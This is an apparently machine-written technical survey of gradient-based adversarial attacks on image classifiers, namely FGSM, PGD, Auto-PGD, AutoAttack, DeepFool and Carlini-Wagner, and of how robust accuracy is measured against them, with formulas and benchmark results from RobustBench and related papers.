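# Gradient-based attacks on image classifiers and defences that avoid adversarial retraining

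## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The most studied case is the image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one of several fixed categories. The alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice, so they may still see a lion when the classifier returns "garbage truck" with high confidence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, credit Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues, both in 2013, with exposing this weakness in neural networks. An attacker who can compute the classifier's derivatives can find such alterations quickly. The defence with the best record so far is to train the classifier on altered images, but this takes a lot of computation and has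 side effects, so researchers have proposed many defences that avoid it.

### The classifier and its gradients

To a classifier, a colour image is a list of numbers x, three for each pixel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network with weights θ turns that list into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K for K classes. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

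pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The predicted label, c(x), is the class with the largest probability.

A loss function L measures how wrong a prediction is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the true label y. It is zero when p_y is 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. Training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights and moves them a small step in the direction that lowers it. A gradient-based attack holds the weights fixed and differentiates the same loss with respect to the image. The resulting gradient, ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel value, and the sign of each entry shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so the tools used to train a network can also be used to attack it.

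### Norms, budgets and threat models

Athalye and colleagues define an adversarial example by two conditions. The altered image x′ must lie close to the original x under some measure of distance, and c(x′) must differ from the true label. Write δ = x′ − x for the perturbation. Three measures of its size are in common use:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. Every value may change, but none by more than the limit.
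- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²). It allows a large change in a few places or a small one everywhere.
- The ℓ0 norm counts how many values change, by whatever amount.

The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of the attacker's perturbation. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ℓ∞ budgets are written as multiples of 1/255. The usual budget is 8/255 (about 0.031, or 3% of the full range) for small images and 4/255 for larger ones. Budgets in different norms have no exact equivalents. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for such images. Papers also scale the ℓ2 norm differently. Athalye and colleagues normalise it by the number of pixels and so use ℓ2 budgets as small as 0.005, which must be converted before they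 can be compared with 0.5.

A norm is a proxy for whether a person would notice the change to an image, chosen because it is easy to compute. Real attackers don't have to stay within a norm bound, and a sticker on a road sign exceeds every budget above. But using a norm lets researchers make a precise claim that others can try to refute.

The budget is one part of the threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and every detail of the defence. If the defence draws random numbers when it classifies an image, the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn. A black-box attacker has no access to the network's internals and must work from its outputs or from a substitute model. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong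 label. Targeted attacks are harder, so withstanding them is less of an achievement for a defence. Athalye and colleagues still use them on ImageNet because many of its thousand categories are similar, and an untargeted attack could succeed through a minor error such as confusing two breeds of dog.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a system classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under attack. Under the ideal definition, an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the system classifies it correctly for every perturbation δ within the budget. Since δ = 0 is within the budget, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

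Nobody can try every perturbation δ, so an evaluator runs an attack that proposes one or more per image and counts the images that the classifier still gets right. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed attack may simply have been too weak, so this count is an upper bound on the number of robust images. As Athalye and colleagues explain, one working attack therefore refutes a defence, while the defender has to argue that no attack can work.

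A model's accuracy can differ widely between two attacks, so testing with only the weaker one overstates its robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a classifier with 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD (projected gradient descent, the standard iterative attack) but 42.43% under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks commonly used as the standard test.

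For a few networks, researchers can also establish a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's answer on a given image. RobustBench, the field's main public leaderboard, lists one small network with 32.24% provable accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

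### Datasets and the leaderboard

Most of the evidence comes from four collections of labelled images. MNIST holds small grey handwritten digits, and nearly every method does well on it. CIFAR-10 has 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size in 100 classes. The version of ImageNet used in classification papers has 1,000 classes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) lists 1,281,167 training and 50,000 validation images for it. The organisers never released the labels of the test images, so researchers report results on the validation set, often on a sample of it.

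The choice of test images affects measured robust accuracy. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report 62.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a large ImageNet model, measured on 1,000 images. RobustBench lists the same model at 59.56%. Differences of a point or two between papers therefore mean little unless the papers used the same test images.

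Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, test all entries in the same way to separate real progress from overestimated robustness. They run AutoAttack on every model, invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and rank models by the lowest robust accuracy found so far. Stronger attacks matter because AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, as it did for an entry near the top that uses MeanSparse, a component added to a network after adversarial training. On the leading CIFAR-10 network, MeanSparse appeared to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the component lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% for the network without it.

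Croce and colleagues restrict which models can enter their standard test so that its results stay meaningful. A model must have gradients that are generally non-zero, give the same output each time for the same image, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. They argue that defences which break these rules, except those with provable guarantees, often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The rules exclude many of the alternatives to adversarial training, including those that randomise the image. These defences have no neutral leaderboard, so the only evidence on their robustness is what their developers and later attackers have published.

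### Adversarial training, the yardstick

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed adversarial training in 2014, and Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form in 2018. Ordinary training picks the weights that minimise the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training picks the weights that minimise the average worst-case loss:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

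The trainer handles the outer minimum but can only approximate the inner maximum, the attacker's problem, because nobody can solve it exactly. For each batch of images, the program runs a few steps of PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the resulting adversarial examples with their correct labels. Athalye and colleagues examined this defence alongside eight others accepted at a machine-learning conference in 2018 and found no sign that it worked merely by hiding gradients. Their attacks reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 47%. RobustBench now lists Madry and colleagues' model at 44.04%.

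The top scores have risen a lot since then. The table lists the leading RobustBench models as of spring 2026, with ordinarily trained networks for comparison.

| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, adversarial training | 93.68% | 73.71% |
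| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16, adversarial training | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16, adversarial training | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L, adversarial training | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The zeros mean that an undefended classifier gets nothing right under a white-box attack at these budgets. For ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports a figure higher than 59.68%: 71.0% under AutoAttack, for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. RobustBench's table of downloadable models does not include this network, so 59.68% is the safer benchmark, but the 71.0% suggests that more scale may still improve robustness.

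### Why look for anything else

The plainest reason to avoid adversarial retraining is the computation it requires. Reznik and colleagues describe four strong ImageNet classifiers that were trained with three PGD steps for every weight update. Three of the four models were trained for 300 passes through the data. Each PGD step needs a forward and backward pass, so an update takes roughly four times as much computation as in ordinary training. The top CIFAR-10 entry also used 300 million synthetic images, six thousand for every real one in the training set. Cutting the attack to a single gradient step saves most of the extra computation but can fail badly. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, the simplest one-step version at 8/255 ended with 84.89% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. Better one-step methods avoid this collapse, but at 8/255 the best of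 them in that comparison reached only the 42.43% robust accuracy quoted above.

The protection also depends on the perturbations used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training on ℓ∞ examples gives only limited robustness in other norms. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated testing, also attacks ten of RobustBench's ℓ∞ models in the ℓ2 norm and the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), on the premise that testing in a single norm hides the worst failures. Scale seems to reduce this dependence somewhat. Wang reports gains of about 14 and 13 points over the previous best ℓ2 and ℓ1 results for models trained only on ℓ∞ examples. Results are mixed for image changes that aren't defined by a norm. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 classifiers on images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network scored 74.4%, and three adversarially trained ones scored between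 22.0% and 38.8%. However, they find that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption.

A classifier can be stable within a perturbation budget and still see images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen robust models that were not used to make the pictures matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were designed to be hard, so the gap may be smaller on everyday photographs.

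Robust models are also less accurate on clean images, and the cause is disputed. The table above understates this loss, because the robust CIFAR-10 model is a much larger network than the ordinary one beside it and was trained on far more data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 RobustBench models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models were on average 7.59 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.47 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 points on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons use a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. This makes the CIFAR-100 average the least reliable, and the gap there falls to 13.96 points when only exact matches are counted. The ImageNet matches were all exact.

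The last reason is practical: an organisation may already be using a classifier, perhaps one it bought and cannot retrain. Many proposed defences suit this situation because they add a preprocessing step g before the existing classifier f, computing f(g(x)) instead of f(x). If g could remove the perturbation and leave the image otherwise unchanged, it would make classification more robust without changing the classifier's weights.

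A defence counts as an alternative to adversarial training if the classifier itself never trains on adversarial examples. The classifier may still train on images with random noise added, since no attacker chose the noise. A developer may also train a separate generative model on clean images to clean up inputs, or train a separate detector, even on adversarial examples, as long as the classifier stays unchanged. When a paper combines such a component with an adversarially trained classifier, the component's contribution is the difference it makes under an attack that takes it into account. For MeanSparse on the leading CIFAR-10 network, that difference was −0.61 points.

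## Attacks that maximise the loss within a fixed budget

Attackers with a fixed budget follow the gradient of the loss to approximate the inner maximum of adversarial training. Their methods differ in the number of steps, the step size and the loss they increase. Evaluations of a defence depend on these choices, because a badly configured attack can make a vulnerable network look robust.

### One step along the gradient

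Szegedy and colleagues found their adversarial examples with a general-purpose optimiser that was too slow to use during training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single formula. Close to the image x, the loss is roughly a linear function of the perturbation:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + gᵀδ, where g = ∇ₓL(x, y)

The attacker cannot change L(x, y), so the task reduces to making gᵀδ, the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ, as large as possible. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker set each δᵢ anywhere between −ε and ε, independently of the others. The best choice is ε wherever gᵢ is positive and −ε wherever it is negative:

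δ = ε · sign(g)

Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) raises the linearised loss by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. It needs one forward and one backward pass. It changes a value by the full ε even if the gradient there is tiny, because under this norm a smaller change would not allow larger changes elsewhere.

Under an ℓ2 budget all the values draw on one allowance, so the attacker should change most the values where the gradient is largest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gᵀδ cannot exceed ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, and it reaches that limit only when δ points in the direction of g. The best perturbation is therefore

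δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

and it raises the linearised loss by ε‖g‖₂. Kurakin and colleagues called this version the Fast Gradient L2 method, according to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

Either formula can push a pixel value below 0 or above 1, outside the valid range. In practice attackers clip the result back into range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. Clipping reduces the attack's effect. For example, the background of an MNIST digit is already black, so clipping cancels any change that would darken it.

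### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier shows why such faint changes can work. Suppose it computes a score s = wᵀx + b from the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and picks one of two classes by the sign of s. Let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and let ε be 8/255. The sign perturbation moves all 3,072 terms of the sum in the same direction, so if no value needs clipping the score shifts by

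3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

Every image whose score lies within 0.96 of zero can be pushed into the other class. If the attacker instead picks the sign of each change at random, most of the terms cancel. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation is

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The sign perturbation is thus about 55 times as effective as a typical random one of the same ℓ∞ size. This ratio is the square root of the number of input values, which is 3,072 here. For a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture, with 150,528 values, it is about 388. A classifier can therefore withstand many random perturbations at the full budget even when adversarial examples exist within that budget, so random noise is a poor test of robustness.

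Goodfellow and colleagues note that, in general, with n inputs and an average weight size of m, the attack shifts the score by εmn, although the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation does not grow with n. The shift grows in proportion to n only if the weights do not shrink as inputs are added. The attack's advantage over random signs doesn't depend on this, because smaller weights reduce both shifts by the same factor.

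FGSM is exact for a linear model because the gradient has the same direction everywhere, as *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) points out. When Goodfellow and colleagues used it with ε = 0.25 on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them after a change that large. Deep networks are only partly linear, but at the same budget the attack still gave one an error rate of 89.4% on MNIST, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

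The same experiments support the point about noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image, which becomes a worse guide the further the attack moves. *Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026), a small teaching study, compared FGSM with a 20-step attack on an ordinarily trained MNIST network. At ε = 0.02, accuracy was 97.67% under FGSM and 97.58% under the 20-step attack. At ε = 0.15, it fell to 60.20% and 32.47%, respectively.

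Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, used an iterative version of FGSM, which takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. They also described a targeted form, which increases the probability of the class that the network considers least likely for the original image, so that a dog might become an aeroplane. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the iteration from a random point and treated it as an instance of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimising under constraints. Since the attack raises the loss, it is really gradient ascent, but the name has stuck. For an ℓ∞ budget it runs like this:

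1. Draw each entry of δ at random between −ε and ε, add δ to the image x, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. Call this starting point x⁰.
2. At step t, compute the gradient g of the loss at the current image xᵗ.
3. Move every value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss: z = xᵗ + α · sign(g).
4. Project z back into the budget by moving any value that lies more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value.
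5. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1. The result is xᵗ⁺¹.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, and stop early if the classifier's label changes.
7. If the label hasn't changed, start again from a new random point, up to a chosen number of restarts.

An image counts as robust only if every run fails. Steps 4 and 5 combine into one rule, which *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) gives for pixel values from 0 to 255. On the scale from 0 to 1 it reads

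xᵢᵗ⁺¹ = min{1, xᵢ + ε, max{0, xᵢ − ε, zᵢ}}

For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker replaces sign(g) in step 3 with g/‖g‖₂. The projection then shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer.

### What each setting does

The step size α and the number of steps limit how much the attack can change each input value. A perturbation that starts at −ε needs 2ε/α steps to reach +ε. Mądry and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network with 20 steps of 2/255 at ε = 8/255, where eight steps are enough to cross the permitted range. Hummel and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.01 at every budget up to 0.30, so at the largest budget their attack could move a value by at most 0.20 in a range 0.60 wide. This made little difference on an undefended network, whose accuracy still fell to 0.41%, but on a robust network the same settings could miss adversarial examples that lie within the budget.

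Steps can also be too long. With α = 2ε, every value with a non-zero gradient lands on the edge of its permitted range at each step, so the attack jumps between extreme points and never settles. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, compared step sizes on published networks, using 100 steps and five restarts. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, a step of ε/4 left 44.83% accuracy and a step of 2ε left 46.46%. On a network that Zhang and Wang had trained with a method called feature scattering, the longer step worked better, leaving 57.31% accuracy compared with 66.79% for the shorter one. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences distort the loss so much that a rough search works better than small steps that follow the gradient. An evaluator who tries only one step size may therefore overestimate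 the robustness of either kind of network.

More steps usually strengthen the attack, with diminishing returns. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 87.3% accurate on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. But Croce and Hein found that the loss often stops rising after a few steps, even in runs of 1,000, so a large step count alone is weak evidence of a strong attack.

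The random start helps the attack leave places where the gradient gives no useful direction, such as a saddle point, where the loss is flat although higher points lie nearby. Restarts let it explore more of the permitted region, which *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes is especially useful against models trained for robustness. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network at ε = 0.3, one 40-step run left 93.2% accuracy and 20 runs left 90.4%. Lengthening the single run to 100 steps left 91.8%, so the extra restarts helped more than the extra steps here, but they required much more computation.

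Hummel and colleagues found that accuracy at ε = 0.15 varied little between starts, staying between 32.36% and 32.54% across five random seeds. Restarts could still strengthen the attack, because different images may fail in different runs while the total stays the same. Counting the images classified correctly in all five runs would test this.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses fell in a narrow range without outliers, although the end points lay far apart. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does. The conjecture has held up well for their own CIFAR-10 network, where Croce and Hein's improved algorithm, using the same cross-entropy loss, lowered accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point more than the best fixed-step PGD. It is a poor guide to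 defences in general, because on some networks the cross-entropy loss has almost no gradient for PGD to follow.

### Which loss to increase

Cross-entropy, the loss used in training, is the obvious choice. Its gradient with respect to the image is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ, summing over the wrong classes i

If the network is very confident in the right answer, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so all the coefficients are close to 0. In exact arithmetic this would not stop a sign-based attack, which ignores the gradient's magnitude. But single precision rounds small enough numbers to zero, and if the whole gradient becomes zero, so does its sign, and the attack leaves the image unchanged.

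A network can reach this state without being robust. Multiplying all its logits by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged but pushes p_y towards 1. Croce and Hein showed this with a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD found almost no adversarial examples. After they divided the logits by a constant, which also leaves the decisions unchanged, the same attack found far more.

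Carlini and Wagner's margin loss avoids the softmax and works on the logits directly:

margin loss = max over i ≠ y of zᵢ, minus z_y

It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, so raising it leads straight to the attacker's goal. Its size still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle disable this loss too. They therefore proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the margin by another difference between logits:

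DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If someone multiplies all the logits by a constant, the numerator and the denominator grow by the same factor and the loss stays the same. Adding a constant to all of them changes nothing either. A three-class example, in which the correct class has the largest logit, shows the difference:

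| Loss | Logits 10, 6, 2 | Logits 1,000, 600, 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.018 | 0 after rounding |
| Margin | −4 | −400 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The denominator also makes the search favour images that are about to change label over images in which all the scores have merely moved closer together. For a correctly classified image, the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0, and it is close to 0 when the runner-up's score is nearly as high as the correct class's while the third-highest score remains lower.

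For a targeted attack on class t, Croce and Hein put z_y − z_t in the numerator and replace z₍₃₎ in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. If the denominator kept z₍₃₎, a target class with the third-largest logit would make the numerator and denominator equal, so the loss would stay at −1 and its gradient would be zero.

Across the PGD variants compared, attacks using the margin loss left some networks with up to 21 percentage points more accuracy than attacks using DLR, and never left any with more than 5 points less. The two losses perform similarly on average, so the main benefit of DLR's rescaling is that it protects against occasional large failures.

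### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD sets the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of steps. The first step has size 2ε, which lets the attack search widely at the start, and the algorithm later halves the step size whenever progress is poor. For momentum, each move combines 75% of the new gradient step with 25% of the previous move.

The algorithm reviews its progress at checkpoints that become more frequent towards the end. In a run of 100 steps they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

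- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

After halving the step size, the attack restarts from the image with the highest loss so far, because short steps are useful only for searching a small area and the best point found is the natural place to search. In a longer run, the checkpoints are further apart, so the attack explores for longer before narrowing its search.

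Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. It did worse mostly on defences where a very long step of 2ε worked best.

On average, the choice of loss made more difference than the step rule. With the most reliable fixed-step version, average accuracy was 54.84% under cross-entropy and 50.42% under the margin loss, a gap of more than four points. Auto-PGD lowered these averages to 54.00% and 49.46%, about one point each. With the DLR loss, the drop was nearly two points, from 50.47% to 48.53%.

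### AutoAttack

No single attack works on every network, so Croce and Hein combined four into AutoAttack and fixed all their settings. An image counts as robust only if it survives all of them:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy makes one untargeted run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss makes nine runs of 100 steps, each aimed at a different wrong class. On CIFAR-10 this covers every wrong class, and on larger datasets it covers the nine with the highest scores.
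- FAB, also in a targeted form with nine classes, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack makes 5,000 queries in a random search that uses the network's scores and no gradients.

The table gives accuracy on five CIFAR-10 networks at budgets of 8/255 or 0.031. Carmon and colleagues used adversarial training with additional unlabelled images, and Wang and Zhang used a variant of adversarial training. Pang and colleagues replaced the usual training loss, and Xiao and colleagues built a network whose output jumps abruptly as the image changes. The last column gives the accuracy that each defence's developers had reported.

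| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
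| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

On the first network, targeted Auto-PGD causes almost all of the drop in accuracy, and the other three attacks together remove only another 0.01 points. This is typical of conventional adversarial training. On Wang and Zhang's network, the attacks succeed on partly different images, so accuracy under all four combined is almost two points lower than under the best single attack. Xiao and colleagues' network completely defeats FAB, which depends on gradients, but not the gradient-free Square Attack. Square Attack also did best on most of the MNIST networks.

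Targeted Auto-PGD was the most dependable of the four attacks across all the deterministic networks in the study. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack, while the largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. The 89-point gap occurred on Pang and colleagues' network, which would have seemed highly robust if tested with cross-entropy alone.

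### What AutoAttack did to earlier claims

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. It found lower accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the one exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used a PGD variant with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

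The corrections changed the ranking of the methods. The highest claimed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 68.7%, for a network by Zhang and Xu. AutoAttack reduced it to 36.45%, below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' older network. Carmon and colleagues' network ranked first with 59.53%, down from a claimed 62.5%. Most of the leading networks after the retest used some form of adversarial training.

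One MNIST network provides an independent check on AutoAttack's accuracy. The network's developers had proved that at least 93.32% of test images were safe at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack left 93.96% correctly classified, so it missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the test images. The developers' own attack had left 96.38%. However, the network was built to make such proofs possible, and AutoAttack may be less accurate on other networks.

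AutoAttack was clearly less accurate on Xiao and colleagues' network, where its standard version left 18.50% accuracy. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. They presented AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, and later work, including the attack adapted to MeanSparse, supports treating it as only a minimum. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested a defence that purifies images with a randomised generative model. They measured 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with gradients averaged over the defence's random draws.

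## Attacks that search for the smallest successful change

A fixed-budget attack shows whether an image can be misclassified within one chosen ε, but not how close to that limit the nearest adversarial example lies. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to c(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1

The result is a distance d(x) for each image, which is zero if the classifier already gets the image wrong. Robust accuracy at any budget is then the share of images whose distance exceeds it:

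ρ(ε) = share of test images with d(x) > ε

Suppose the smallest successful changes found for four images have sizes 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, where 0 means the image was already misclassified. Clean accuracy is then 75%, and robust accuracy is 50% at a budget of 0.5 and 25% at 0.7. One run per image therefore gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget. Like any robust accuracy measured by attack, the curve is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

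Gradient descent can't solve this problem directly. The predicted label changes in jumps, so the condition c(x + δ) ≠ y has no useful derivative. The attacks below differ mainly in how they get around this.

### DeepFool

For a linear classifier with two classes and score s = wᵀx + b, the boundary s = 0 is a flat surface, and the shortest route to it has an exact formula. Under the ℓ2 norm the smallest perturbation is

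δ = −(s / ‖w‖₂²) · w

and its length is |s| / ‖w‖₂. Under the ℓ∞ norm every value moves by |s| / ‖w‖₁. Take the earlier example of 3,072 weights of size 0.01, and an image with a score of 0.5. Here ‖w‖₂ is about 0.554 and ‖w‖₁ is 30.72, so if no value needs clipping the distances are

0.5 / 0.554 ≈ 0.90 in ℓ2, and 0.5 / 30.72 ≈ 0.0163, or about 4.2/255, in ℓ∞

Because all the weights have the same size, the same perturbation gives both distances. It is well within the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but its ℓ2 norm is nearly twice the usual budget of 0.5.

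Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, applied this formula repeatedly to networks whose boundaries are curved. For several classes, the ℓ2 version works as follows:

1. For every class k other than the original label, compute the difference between its score and the original label's score, and the gradient wₖ of that difference.
2. Divide the size of each difference by ‖wₖ‖₂. This estimates the distance to each class as if the network were linear.
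3. Move to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
4. Repeat from the new image until the label changes.
5. Lengthen the total perturbation by 2%, because the steps can end exactly on the boundary without crossing it.

The method has no step size to tune. On one CIFAR-10 network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found perturbations averaging 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 norm, in 1.1 seconds each on a laptop. Szegedy and colleagues' optimiser took more than 50 seconds to reach 2.4%. FGSM averaged 12%, but the comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage because it is designed for the ℓ∞ norm, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

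DeepFool is a greedy algorithm and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, because it stops once it crosses the boundary and doesn't search for a nearer crossing. The next attack found much smaller perturbations, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had believed that DeepFool's were close to the minimum.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the condition on the label with a penalty that gradient descent can reduce. For a target class t, their ℓ2 attack searches over a new variable w, with one entry per pixel value:

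x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ, minus z_t; −κ )

The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second is a targeted variant of the margin loss, which falls as the target's logit approaches the highest of the other logits. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms.

Computing the penalty from logits avoids a problem with its scale. When the penalty depended on probabilities, its average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search was hundreds of thousands of times too large near the end, so distance no longer affected the search. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST with randomly chosen targets, a penalty based on the difference between the top scores succeeded on every image when computed from logits, but on only 44%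 when computed from probabilities.

The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so x′ stays in the valid range for any w. Without it, the program would have to clip the image. Clipping after each step disturbs optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, such as Adam, which Carlini and Wagner used. Clipping inside the objective can leave a pixel value stuck outside the valid range, where the derivative is zero. In their tests, though, the change of variables mattered less than the choice of penalty. With the best penalty, the average distance was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective.

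The image never changes class if c is too small, because the distance term dominates, while too large a c makes the perturbation larger than necessary. The best choice is usually the smallest c that works, which the program finds by binary search. In their comparison of penalties, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image and ran 10,000 steps for each value, or 200,000 steps per image.

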